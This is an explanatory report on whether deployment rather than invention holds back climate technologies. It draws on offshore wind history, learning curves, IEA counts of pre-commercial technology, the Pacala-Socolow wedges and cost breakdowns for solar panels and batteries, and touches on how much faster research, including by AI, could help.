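# Is deployment rather than invention the bottleneck for climate and infrastructure solutions?

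## Invention, deployment and what counts as a bottleneck

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions largely means replacing power stations, furnaces, engines and boilers that burn fossil fuels with ones that do not. This replacement has started but is far from complete. *The Economics of Climate Innovation* (Dugoua and Moscona, 2025) puts the renewable share of the world's electricity at 18% in 2000 and about 30% in the mid-2020s. Over the same period, fossil fuels' share of all primary energy fell only from 85% to 81%.

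People in energy policy disagree about what is holding up further progress. Some say that the necessary technologies already exist, and that construction, regulation and slow institutions keep them from spreading. Others say that much of the task still depends on technologies that do not work yet or cost too much. The answer affects how much help could come from advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people at most work done on a computer, including research. Faster research does little for a project held up by construction, regulation or slow institutions.

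In this report, invention means finding and proving a new technical solution, up to a working prototype. Demonstration means building the first full-size units to show that the technology works outside the laboratory. Deployment means financing, permitting, building and connecting many units of a technology that already works. Diffusion means the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in organisations and habits that it requires.

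### From eleven turbines to an industry

Offshore wind went through all four stages in about 35 years. It required only modest invention, since Denmark had built up an onshore wind industry after the oil crises of the 1970s and the first turbines at sea were onshore models on concrete foundations in shallow water. Nobody knew whether they would run there. Few people thought they would, according to Ørsted's *Making green energy affordable* (2019), a favourable account by the company that built them.

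The demonstration was Vindeby, a wind farm off the Danish island of Lolland. According to the timeline in *Vindeby Offshore Wind Farm*, an entry in Tethys, an American database on wind and marine energy, a predecessor of Ørsted launched the project in June 1989. Foundation work began in March 1991, and the whole farm was running by 1 September. It had 11 turbines and a capacity of 5 megawatts (MW), enough for 2,200 Danish homes. Vindeby showed that the idea worked but very little about price, since the governments behind such pilots cared mainly about feasibility. Small farms followed for a decade, the largest with a capacity of 40 MW.

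Deployment started in 2002 with Horns Rev 1, a 160 MW farm in the North Sea and the first with its own offshore substation. According to Ørsted, the industry built 0.25 gigawatts (GW) in its first ten years, 6.4 GW in the next ten and 12.3 GW in the six after that. Diffusion overlapped with deployment. For example, Danish pension funds learned to treat a wind farm as an ordinary investment and began to buy in early in a project, when the risk of delays and overruns is greatest. The world had 92.5 GW in 19 markets at the end of 2025, according to the *Global Offshore Wind Report 2026* (2026) from GWEC, the industry's trade association. The average new turbine had a capacity of 10.3 MW, about twice that of the entire Vindeby farm.

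NASA developed technology readiness levels in the 1970s to measure progress along this path, from level 1, a basic idea, to level 9, a product on sale. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, added level 10 for products that compete commercially but still need work to fit into the energy system, and level 11 for those with predictable growth. A small laboratory prototype is at level 4. A first-of-a-kind plant, the first commercial-size plant of a new design, is at level 8. Dugoua and Moscona place floating offshore wind turbines at level 8 and ordinary ones, fixed to the seabed, at level 10. They also warn that real technologies return to earlier stages and sometimes drop down the scale.

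Technology readiness levels measure how mature a technology is, but leave out most of the other factors that affect its adoption. The US Department of Energy's companion scale, *Adoption Readiness Levels*, covers factors such as demand and market fit, on the reasoning that technical feasibility alone doesn't determine whether a technology is adopted.

### How building more lowers the cost

The stages feed back into one another. Building more units usually makes each one cheaper, and cheaper units find more buyers. Wright described the effect in 1936, from the cost of aeroplanes. In its simplest form Wright's law, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) applies to the choice between competing technologies, is

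C(x) = C₁ × x⁻ᵇ

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is cumulative output (everything built so far) and b measures how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, wherever one starts. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is therefore

learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

Wright's aeroplanes had a learning rate of 20%, which makes b about 0.32. If the first aeroplane costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64, the eighth 51 and the sixteenth 41. After ten doublings, at aeroplane number 1,024, the cost is about 11. The first 20% saving took one extra aeroplane, but the tenth took 512. An industry's costs therefore fall more slowly as it ages, even if the learning rate never changes.

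*Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report of the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), models how cost and deployment affect each other. For onshore wind worldwide, it estimates a learning rate of about 25% and finds that a 1% fall in cost goes with roughly 1.5% more building each year, which lowers the cost again. Politics also affects this cycle. By 2012, European governments were cutting budgets after the financial crisis, and offshore wind had to get cheaper or lose their support.

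The cost of offshore wind power kept rising for years after the first utility-scale farm was built. Ørsted puts it at about €90 per megawatt-hour in the early 2000s and €167 by 2012. In its *Offshore wind cost reduction pathways study* (2012), the Crown Estate, which leases out the British seabed, attributed the increase to commodity prices, exchange rates, supply-chain bottlenecks, poor reliability and the move to deeper water. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) uses the learning curve only for technologies that are already commercial, because costs may rise before that point.

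The cost then fell to about €65 by 2017. Ørsted summarises the history as an 18% fall in cost for each doubling of capacity, which may be a fair average but describes any particular period poorly. The company's own volumes imply about one and a half doublings between 2011 and 2017, which at that rate would have cut the cost by roughly a quarter, but it actually fell by about 60%. Capacity only loosely reflects the other changes in those years: turbines more than doubled in size, new suppliers entered, and a British contract scheme let developers place large orders ahead of time.

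Dugoua and Moscona plot the costs of solar panels and batteries against both the number of patents and the number of units, and the two fit about equally well. Some of the savings that people credit to building may therefore be due to research, which is another problem with reading the curve as cause and effect.

Still, if people do learn by building, delaying one plant also delays the lessons and savings that later plants would have drawn from it. *To Innovate, We Need To Build*, published in 2022 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this point about permits.

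### Five kinds of bottleneck

A bottleneck is the stage or input whose improvement would most increase the speed or output of the whole process. Identifying one requires comparing stages and inputs, not just finding a delay. For example, a permit that takes three years is not the bottleneck if the factory cannot deliver the turbines for five years.

Five kinds are worth separating, because they call for different remedies.

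1. Missing knowledge. Nobody yet knows how to do the thing, or how to do it reliably. Fusion is a plain case: according to IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026), its fuel cycle and materials are still not ready for scale-up.
2. High cost. The technology works, but too few buyers will pay for it. Several first-of-a-kind projects in low-emission steel and in direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, needed emergency funding or cut jobs in 2025. Interest counts here too. Dardour and colleagues estimate the real cost of capital for a standard renewable project at about 3% a year in the United States and above 10% in the riskiest economies.
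3. Scarce physical inputs. There is money and a design, and not enough of some component, material or machine. In 2025 demand for gas turbines outran Western factories, and new gas plants became dearer and slower to arrive.
4. Slow procedure. An answer will come, and may well be yes, but it takes years. ITIF cites an official average of 4.5 years for an American federal environmental impact statement, while cautioning that the underlying data are patchy.
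5. Refusal by people with power to block. A government, court, landowner or town says no, and waiting does not help. Dugoua and Moscona give the sudden reversal of American policy on wind power as an example of how fast political support can disappear.

Slow procedure and refusal are easy to confuse because opponents often work through procedures. For example, a lawsuit by a group called Save Long Beach Island held up a new offshore wind zone off New York. The lawsuit looks like an ordinary delay on a project timeline, but hiring more staff at the permitting agency would not have ended the group's opposition.

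Real projects also face a mix of bottlenecks. Windtech International, a trade magazine, reports that about 25 GW of offshore wind outside China has its consents and is ready to build, but is waiting for investment decisions, grid connections, auction results or subsidies. Some of those farms are held up by cost and others by procedure, and the total does not separate the two.

The bottleneck also changes over time. For offshore wind, it was a lack of knowledge in 1991, a shortage of ships and factories in the 2000s, and an uncompetitive price in 2012. Offshore wind power still costs more than twice as much as onshore, at $78 per megawatt-hour compared with $33 in 2025, according to world averages from Dardour and colleagues. GWEC now asks governments for help with grids, permits, finance, supply chains and public trust, which covers most of the list above.

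### Speeding up one stage of a sequence

When stages follow one another, simple arithmetic shows how much a faster stage is worth:

overall speed-up = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₙ/sₙ)

Each f is a stage's share of the original total time, and each s is how many times faster that stage becomes. A stage that does not change has s = 1. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer processors in 1967.

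A hypothetical power project takes ten years: one for design, then four in an interconnection queue, two for permits and three for construction. An interconnection queue is the list of proposed plants waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. If design becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.1/10 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.91 of its original time, or 9.1 years, a speed-up of 1.10.

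| What changes | Total years | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| Design ten times faster | 9.1 | 1.10 |
| Design takes no time at all | 9.0 | 1.11 |
| Queue twice as fast | 8.0 | 1.25 |
| Design, queue and permits all ten times faster | 3.7 | 2.70 |

Halving the queue would save more time than eliminating design. Even if design took no time at all, the project would be only 1.11 times faster, because the other nine years would remain. In pure mathematics, by contrast, Duraisamy (2025) guesses in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up perhaps 90% of the bottleneck. That share would limit the speed-up to tenfold, which Duraisamy considers plausible from AI.

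The formula holds only if the stages don't overlap and don't affect one another, and real projects often break these conditions. If the developer could seek permits while waiting in the queue, the project would take eight years, and faster permits would save no time because the queue would still take four years. A better design might also need fewer permits or halve the construction time. The formula would count that as a gain in permitting or construction, even though it came from the design.

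Tools can allow steps that were done one after another to be done at the same time. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses the example of improving a robot factory. Workers must find a possible improvement, install it, test it and repeat, and adding researchers doesn't remove the waiting. An accurate enough simulator would remove it, because it would let them run many of the tests at once.

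Finally, the arithmetic covers a single completed project. It leaves out blocked projects and what builders learn from one plant to the next.

### Two claims

Some argue that deployment is the main constraint on climate and infrastructure solutions. In 2022, for example, ITIF argued that a major hurdle for many American clean-energy projects was regulation and permitting, rather than technology, financing or uncertain costs.

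A broader version appears in the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026). The agency tracks 640 energy technologies and finds that about 115 are commercially available but not yet adopted. Around 40% of designs that were not yet commercial in 2020 have since climbed at least one level, compared with only 20% of designs already at level 9. The count is limited as evidence about the climate because it gives a building material the same weight as a new way of making steel. The IEA also says that not all of the 115 should succeed, because better approaches overtake some of them.

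The other claim is that the deployment bottleneck limits what AI can add. This claim also assumes that AI will speed up invention far more than it speeds up grid studies, permits, finance and construction. Economists use the same reasoning more generally in weak-link models, in which the least productive of several necessary inputs limits total output.

AI could help a great deal even if deployment is the main constraint, if most of the lost years turn out to be analysis and paperwork, as in the last row of the table. It could also disappoint in a field where invention is the constraint, because it may not be able to speed up the experiments.

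## How much of the needed emission cuts depends on unfinished technology

People have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether the world already has the technology it needs. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, wrote that known technological options could stabilise carbon dioxide in the air at a broad range of levels over the next century or more. The physicist Martin Hoffert and colleagues disputed this in the journal *Science* in 2002. Fossil fuels then supplied about 10 terawatts of power. NASA Goddard's *Energy for a Greenhouse Planet*, which summarises their argument, says the world might need several times as much from carbon-free sources by mid-century, even with better energy efficiency. Hoffert and colleagues found severe shortcomings in every candidate they examined, from ordinary wind and solar power to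 fusion and solar panels in orbit, and called for a broad programme of intensive research.

Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow of Princeton University answered in the same journal in 2004, arguing that humanity already knew how to deal with the problem for the next fifty years. The dispute was also political because the Bush administration was calling for "revolutionary technologies". Pacala said the study proved that "we have the technology several times over", according to Grist's *Climate Stability Possible with Current Technology, Researchers Say*.

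### Seven wedges or thirty-one

Pacala and Socolow started from emissions of about 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year (7 GtC). A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They expected emissions to double in fifty years if nobody acted, and proposed holding them flat instead, as a first step towards stabilising carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million. On a graph, the gap between the rising line and the flat one is a triangle, which they cut into seven wedges. Each wedge is an activity that avoids nothing at the start and 1 GtC a year by the fiftieth year, growing in a straight line. Over the whole period it avoids

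½ × 50 years × 1 GtC per year = 25 GtC

and seven wedges avoid 175 GtC.

Avoiding 1 GtC of emissions a year by replacing coal power with wind would take about 1.8 million 1 MW turbines. An efficient coal plant emits roughly 0.19 kg of carbon per kilowatt-hour, so the turbines would have to replace about 5,300 terawatt-hours of coal power a year. Each turbine produces about 2.9 gigawatt-hours a year if it averages a third of its full output. Pacala and Socolow estimated that two million turbines would be needed, about 50 times the wind capacity at the time.

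Pacala and Socolow listed 15 options, each already operating somewhere at industrial scale. But a wedge of solar power required 700 times the solar capacity of 2004. The two papers differ largely over whether a technology that must grow 700-fold counts as already existing. They differ less about the longer run, since Pacala and Socolow also wanted research on revolutionary technologies for the second half of the century.

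In 2013 Hoffert returned to the question with Steven Davis, Long Cao and Ken Caldeira in *Rethinking wedges*. By then emissions had reached about 10 GtC a year, and holding them flat for fifty years would no longer keep warming below 2°C. *Rethinking wedges* counted 9 wedges to stop emissions from growing, 10 more to bring them to zero, and 12 "hidden" wedges, for a total of 31. The hidden wedges represent improvements that the baseline forecast already assumes, such as economies burning less carbon for each dollar of output. They are the most debatable part of the count, because some of that improvement would probably happen without climate policy.

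With 15 options for supplying seven wedges, Pacala could fairly say that the world had more than enough technology. But if the world needs even 19 wedges, those 15 options are too few unless some supply more than one wedge each.

The world didn't hold emissions flat either. Energy-related emissions were 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to the IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot*. That is about 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC), slightly above the 9.8 GtC that Pacala and Socolow projected for that year without action. Having the know-how was clearly not enough, but these figures alone don't show whether the obstacle was price, procedure or politics.

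### How the IEA counts

A wedge count asks whether a list of options could fill a gap. The IEA instead works backwards from a goal. It models an energy system that reaches net zero in 2050, meaning that removals balance any carbon dioxide still going into the air. It then attributes the cuts to particular technologies and looks up how mature each one is at the time of writing. This gives

pre-commercial share in a year = cuts that year from technologies not yet on the market / all cuts that year

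where cuts are measured against a base year. A pre-commercial technology is one still at the prototype or demonstration stage.

The share of 2050 emission cuts that depends on unfinished technology fell from 46% in the 2021 roadmap to about 35% in the 2023 update, according to the IEA's *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation*. The IEA's 2022 note *The need for net zero demonstration projects* attributes nearly all the cuts required by 2030 to technologies already on the market. The agency repeated this point after the 2023 update in *Advancing Clean Energy Demonstration Projects*.

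The share of 2050 emission cuts that depends on pre-commercial technologies can fall for two reasons. Suppose a scenario needs 100 units of cuts, 46 of them from such technologies. If technologies worth 11 units go on sale, the share falls to 35%. It also falls to 35% if the modellers reassign 11 units from carbon capture to solar panels and electric cars. The first change reflects technical progress and the second a revised forecast, but neither by itself reduces emissions.

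The IEA links the fall to technical progress. By 2023, for example, the first cars with sodium-ion batteries, which need no critical minerals, were reaching the market. But the mix of technologies also changed. Carbon capture supplied 13% of the cuts in the 2021 scenario and under 5% in the 2025 one, according to IEEFA, a think tank sceptical of carbon capture. That comparison extends beyond 2023, but it suggests that the changing mix may explain some of the fall.

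Maturity ratings keep changing too. The IEA made 50 upgrades to its readiness levels because of advances in 2025. Some technologies have moved more slowly than it expected. In 2023 it expected the first commercial small modular reactors to be running by 2026, but in 2026 it still described such reactors as "on the cusp of commercial availability".

The scenario has changed since the 35% figure came out. Emissions kept setting records, so the IEA redesigned the scenario with slower cuts in the near term, as *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) describes. Warming now exceeds 1.5°C for several decades and returns below it by 2100 only if the world removes carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale after 2050. The IEA calls the removal technologies "expensive and unproven at scale". In the 2026 edition, warming peaks at 1.7°C, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article for the climate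 news site Carbon Brief.

A share measured in 2050 leaves out any carbon removal after that year, so the world could come to depend more on unfinished technology even as the official percentage fell. The cause is slow deployment, because every year of high emissions adds to the carbon dioxide that must later be taken out of the air with machines that nobody has yet run at scale. This has happened even though solar panels and batteries had, by 2025, roughly reached the deployment rate that the 2021 scenario set for 2030, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*.

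### Kerry's remark

In 2021 John Kerry, then the American climate envoy, told the BBC that half of the emission cuts in the coming decades would come from technologies "we don't yet have". Grist reported that the remark reopened an old debate about how much existing technology could reduce emissions. The IEA published its roadmap within days, and its figure of almost half seemed to settle the debate in Kerry's favour.

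The IEA's figure supported Kerry's number better than his wording. The technologies included small nuclear reactors, batteries that store energy for months, ships and planes that run on hydrogen or biofuels, and new ways of making steel and concrete. Most of these already existed in some form. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist then at the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, told Grist that the challenge was to make such technologies commercially viable rather than to prove that they worked. Kerry also spoke of cuts over "the coming decades", while the IEA's figure was for the single year 2050.

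Hausfather added that the IEA relied much less on immature technology than many earlier models had. The models behind the IPCC's 2018 report used carbon capture for an average of 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the IEA's scenario needed less than half of that. It also needed to remove 1.9 billion tonnes from the air, compared with 3.5 to 16 billion in the IPCC's models. If Kerry had cited those models, the share of cuts that depends on unfinished technology might well have looked larger.

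### Problems with the percentage

The IEA's own publications show how much depends on the scenario and the end year. In 2020 the IEA gave two figures for the same set of technologies:

| Published | Net zero in | Cuts counted | Pre-commercial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, main scenario | 2070 | all cuts up to 2070 | almost 35% |
| 2020, faster innovation | 2050 | cuts in 2050 | about 45% |
| 2021 | 2050 | cuts in 2050 | 46% |
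| 2023 | 2050 | cuts in 2050 | about 35% |

The first and last rows agree only by coincidence, since one covers total cuts over fifty years on a slow path and the other covers only the final year of a fast path.

A final-year figure also overstates the importance of unfinished technology over the whole period. Suppose yearly cuts grow in a straight line from zero in 2022, and pre-commercial technologies supply none of them until 2030, then a steadily rising share that reaches 35% in 2050. Those technologies would supply only about 19% of all the carbon dioxide avoided between 2022 and 2050. Warming depends mainly on cumulative emissions, which is an argument for using the 19% figure. But temperatures keep rising until emissions fall to about zero, and emissions can't fall that far without the 35% of cuts that pre-commercial technologies supply in 2050.

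The share of cuts attributed to "available" technologies depends on how the word is defined. In the 2020 count, mature technologies accounted for 25% of the cuts and technologies in early adoption for another 41%, according to edie, a trade news site. Counting early-adoption technologies, which have only their first few customers, as available therefore raises the share from a quarter to about two-thirds.

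A more serious problem is that technologies on the market aren't always affordable. Around 80% of the world's solar and wind generation now costs less than coal or gas power, according to the IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels*. But about 115 technologies are on sale and hardly used. Almost 80 of them reached the market more than five years ago, and about half involve hydrogen, carbon capture or buildings. Many new products of this kind cost more than their conventional equivalents, a difference known as the green premium, and most buyers place little value on low emissions. The IEA counts all of these technologies as on the market, along with cheap solar power.

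The World Economic Forum (2024) uses what sounds like a stricter test for industries whose emissions are hard to cut. It finds that "commercially viable technologies" could deliver nearly half of the reductions these industries need. But it also estimates that the industries would have to invest $13 trillion, and their energy suppliers and others another $17 trillion.

The IEA's count understates the research still needed, because a technology can be on sale and still need years of research before many people will buy it. The agency says that innovation must keep cutting the cost of products already on the market.

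The count can also overstate how much technology is missing, because it includes technologies that still need demonstration. According to the IEA, net zero doesn't necessarily require new scientific concepts, and even the most ambitious improvements in its scenario are incremental compared with the discovery of the solar cell or the battery. In its 2022 note, the IEA listed the projects most in need of demonstration, including steel made with hydrogen, cement plants with carbon capture and container ships with new engines. All of these concepts had already worked at pilot scale.

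Such projects lack somebody to pay for a full-size plant. One plant can cost more than $1 billion and usually loses money, though it lowers the risk for those who build the next. The IEA estimated that governments needed to find at least $90 billion for demonstrations by 2026, and 16 of them committed $94 billion in 2022, though these commitments don't guarantee that the plants will be finished. Money is also not the only obstacle, because a full-size plant can fail in ways that a pilot didn't, and it is built to find those failures. Some of the 35% is therefore a problem of knowledge, but people get that knowledge by building and running the technology, and faster laboratory work would help with only part of it.

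### Two correct readings of the same numbers

The 2023 results fit in a small table, and each side of the argument can quote it accurately.

| Technology's status in 2023 | Share of cuts needed by 2030 | Share of cuts needed in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| On the market | nearly all | about 65% |
| Prototype or demonstration | very little | about 35% |

The top row supports the view that deployment is the bottleneck, since it covers nearly all the emission cuts due this decade and most of those due in 2050. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) takes this view, describing the task as one of speed and delivery, not technology. That description is fair for the next few years. A country that misses its 2030 target can't reasonably blame the lack of an invention, though better technology would still be welcome.

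Those who stress invention can point to the 35% in the bottom right-hand corner, without which the scenario never reaches net zero. The share is even higher in heavy industry and long-distance transport. They can also argue, with good reason, that the work can't wait until closer to 2050, because new energy technology takes decades to mature. The IEA calculated in 2022 that to have the missing technologies on sale by 2030, developers would have to get them from first prototype to market 20% faster on average than the quickest energy technologies of the past, and about 40% faster than solar panels. Its schedule had hydrogen-based steel and direct air capture at commercial scale by 2026 at the latest, but the first projects in both fields ran into trouble in 2025.

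## Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries are the clearest successes among low-emission technologies. Until about 1980, space programmes were the main customers for solar panels. The first commercial lithium-ion batteries, sold in 1991, cost over thirty times as much as today's. Both technologies succeeded in invention and deployment, so their histories help show how much each contributed.

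### The fall in prices

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that a solar panel cost $29.07 per watt to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. In July 2026, Chinese panels sold for export at about $0.11 per watt, according to the OPIS benchmark quoted in *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). At that price, the panels for a 7-kilowatt home system cost about $760 before shipping and import duties.

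The last of those figures is a price, while the others are costs, and a price can fall without technical progress. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026), weak demand and sales of old stock pushed panel prices down that July. When production costs then rose, manufacturers asked for higher prices, but many buyers wouldn't pay them.

The price of lithium-ion cells has fallen by about 97% since 1991, according to *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021). The average battery pack, which combines many cells in one casing, costs 92% less than in 2010 after inflation, a fall of about 15% a year, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

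Battery pack prices rose by 5% in 2026, only the second annual rise since the research firm BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010. Prices of packs for stationary storage, which hold electricity for the grid or for a building, rose by 23% to $89 per kilowatt-hour. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the overall increase to soaring demand for storage and to trade disruption. Colthorpe (2026), in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*, reports that BloombergNEF expected storage installations to grow by 45% that year. Prices therefore rose as deployment grew that year, although BloombergNEF still expects a gradual decline over the longer run.

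### Why the learning curve doesn't settle the question

Since the 1970s the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity. The same curve could appear even if building panels had no effect on their cost, so the curve alone is not proof that building them made them cheaper.

Suppose output doubles every three years while laboratory research cuts the cost by 7.2% a year, regardless of how much is produced. After three years the cost is 0.928³, or about 80%, of what it was. A graph of cost against cumulative output would show a steady 20% learning rate, even though none of the reduction came from production experience.

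Cheaper panels attract more buyers, so falling costs can also cause deployment rather than result from it. Some savings also come from other industries. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers mostly made solar cells from silicon wafers (thin slices of silicon) that computer-chip makers had rejected. The price of purified silicon fell from $126 per kilogram in 1980 to $36 in 2001, which accounts for 18% of the fall in panel costs over those years. In a learning curve, that saving is attributed to the number of panels built, though it came mainly from the chip industry.

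### How to divide up the fall in cost

Kavlak and colleagues start from the engineering of a panel instead of a correlation. They first write an equation for its cost, which in simplified form is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

Yield is the share of production that isn't faulty. Factory costs include labour, electricity, maintenance and depreciation, and they depend on the size of the plant:

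factory costs per panel = p₀ × (K / K₀)⁻ᵇ

Here K is the number of panels the plant makes in a year, K₀ is the output of a reference plant, and p₀ is the reference plant's cost per panel. Kavlak and colleagues set b at 0.27, so doubling the size of a plant cuts its factory costs per panel by about 17%.

Next they fill in the equation for three years.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
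| Wafer thickness (thousandths of a millimetre) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Price of purified silicon per kg | $126 | $36 | $26 |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Typical plant output per year | 1 MW | 13.3 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Cost per watt | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |

The third step is to divide the fall in cost among these changes, which is awkward because their effects multiply. If a panel produces twice the power from half the silicon, its silicon cost per watt falls by three-quarters, and there is no obvious way to share the saving between the two improvements. Kavlak and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For each of the three kinds of cost (silicon, other materials and factory costs), they calculate

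contribution = average cost × ln(factor by which the change multiplied that cost)

and add up the three results. The average is the logarithmic mean, (C₂ − C₁) / (ln C₂ − ln C₁), where C₁ and C₂ are the costs at the start and end of the period. With this average, the contributions of all the changes add up to the total fall.

Between 1980 and 2001, for example, efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, which multiplied every cost per watt by 8/13. The averages for silicon, other materials and factory costs were $3.48, $3.91 and $4.94. The contribution of efficiency was therefore

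(3.48 + 3.91 + 4.94) × ln(8/13) ≈ −$6.0 per watt

or 24% of the $25 fall over the period.

Finally, Kavlak and colleagues match each change to a human activity, which takes more judgement. They count a change as research and development if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line. This covers better efficiency, larger wafers and more economical use of silicon. They assign the rise in yield to learning by doing, which means small improvements from repeating routine production. Economies of scale come from bigger plants and bulk buying. They split the savings on materials other than silicon equally between research and scale, and put the cheap silicon from the chip industry under "other".

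### The same method for batteries

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to standard-size cylindrical battery cells, which are slightly larger than AA batteries. They used data from about 280 references to compare cells made in the late 1990s with cells made in the early 2010s. The estimated cost fell from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour.

The largest part of the fall, 38%, came from packing more charge into each cell. A cell of the same size held 1.7 ampere-hours in the first period and 3.1 in the second, so the casing and the factory work cost less per unit of energy stored. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the positive electrode, contributed another 18%. For example, manufacturers had replaced some of the cobalt with less expensive metals.

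The results for the two technologies are similar.

| Source of the fall in cost | Solar panels, 1980–2012 | Battery cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 59% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | nearly 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 2% |
| Other | 12% | 14% |

Advances in chemistry and materials science accounted for more than 90% of the fall in battery costs that came from research, or about half of the total fall. This is one reason people are interested in using AI to search for battery materials.

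The contribution of learning by doing looks surprisingly small, given how often people credit it with making solar power cheap. This is partly because the definition is narrow, so a saving counts as research if engineers notice a problem during routine production but solve it on an experimental line. Machines also do much of the work in both industries, which leaves less for workers to learn by repetition.

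The percentages are less precise than they look. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet (2006) attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute only 8% over the same years. One reason is that Nemet treated all costs as depending on plant size, whereas Kavlak and colleagues exclude materials from the costs that do.

The battery figures are uncertain too, especially for the first period. The average price in the late 1990s was $2,140 per kilowatt-hour, far above the estimated cost of $810, perhaps because most of the cost data came from near 2000, when cells were cheaper. Changes in factory costs could have contributed anywhere from 1% to 26%. Still, research ranked first in nearly all the alternative versions Ziegler and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact shares.

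### Who paid for the research

These results seem to favour invention over deployment. But the research share includes work by companies, and companies do research because they expect to sell something. Kavlak and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect of policies that created a market for solar power, such as guaranteed prices. They assume that private research produced half of the research savings, since it accounted for roughly half of the spending, and add the savings from scale and learning by doing:

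½ × 59% + 22% + 7% ≈ 59%

They round this to 60%. Company research counts towards both research and market policies, so the study can support the claim that either one caused about 60% of the fall. Even if private research had achieved nothing, market policies would still get credit for roughly a third. The 60% probably overstates the policies' effect, because companies would have done some research and built some larger plants without them.

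The answer also depends on the period. About $25 of the $28 fall in costs between 1980 and 2012 came before 2001, so the early years dominate any average measured in dollars. The percentage falls were much closer, at 86% in the first period and 74% in the second. Larger plants contributed 8% of the first fall and 36% of the second, when typical plant output rose 75-fold. Research and plant size mattered about equally in the second period.

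The solar study's data end in 2012, and panel prices have since fallen by roughly another 90%, so the 59% figure is weak evidence about why panels are so cheap today. The battery study's data end in 2015. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes that year's 8% fall to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and a shift to a cheaper chemistry, lithium iron phosphate. The first two have more to do with the market than with research.

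Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, argues that dividing the savings between research and scale overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. This is a fair point about what might have happened otherwise. If one engineer's decision led to both a better cell and a larger factory, the division hides their common cause. But a common cause doesn't change which improvements made the panels cheaper.

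On this evidence, research accounted for most of the fall in solar panel costs in the early decades. A growing market later became about as important, and it paid for much of the research. Companies were already selling panels in 1980, but making them cheap took more than thirty years of further research and expansion. Faster research could have shortened that period, but companies would still have needed large factories and customers for what they produced.

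### What remains when the hardware is cheap

The cost of a solar installation includes the panel, other equipment and soft costs, which are non-equipment costs such as permits, labour, design, sales and finance. In *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023) extended the method from the panel to the whole installation.

MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware* distinguishes soft costs from soft technology, meaning the practices people use to get a system installed, such as permitting rules, design processes and supply-chain management. It reports that the cost of an installed system has fallen by more than 99% since 1980, but that better soft technology contributed only 10–15% of that fall. Soft costs now typically make up 35–64% of the total.

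Soft costs fell largely because the hardware improved. Panels became twice as efficient between 1980 and 2017, which cut the cost of the whole system by 17%. About 40% of that saving was in soft costs. When panels are more efficient, a roof needs fewer of them to produce the same power, so installers have less to carry and fasten down.

Klemun and colleagues give two main reasons why soft technology contributed less. A better panel lowers many different costs at once, while a better permitting process lowers only a few. Hardware improvements also spread around the world because panels can be imported and permitting processes can't. The countries with the best soft technology twenty years ago have kept most of their lead. German soft costs are about half those in the United States.

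American home systems show where the money goes. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, published cost benchmarks for early 2017. Home Innovation, a building research company, gives these figures from them:

| Part of the price of an American home system, 2017 | Dollars per watt |
|---|---|
| Equipment | 0.89 |
| Finding and signing up customers | 0.34 |
| Overhead | 0.31 |
| Permits, inspection and grid connection | 0.10 |
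| Everything else, including installation labour and profit | 1.16 |
| Total | 2.80 |

If the equipment had been free, the price would still have been $1.91 per watt. Finding a customer cost about three times the 2026 export price of a Chinese panel.

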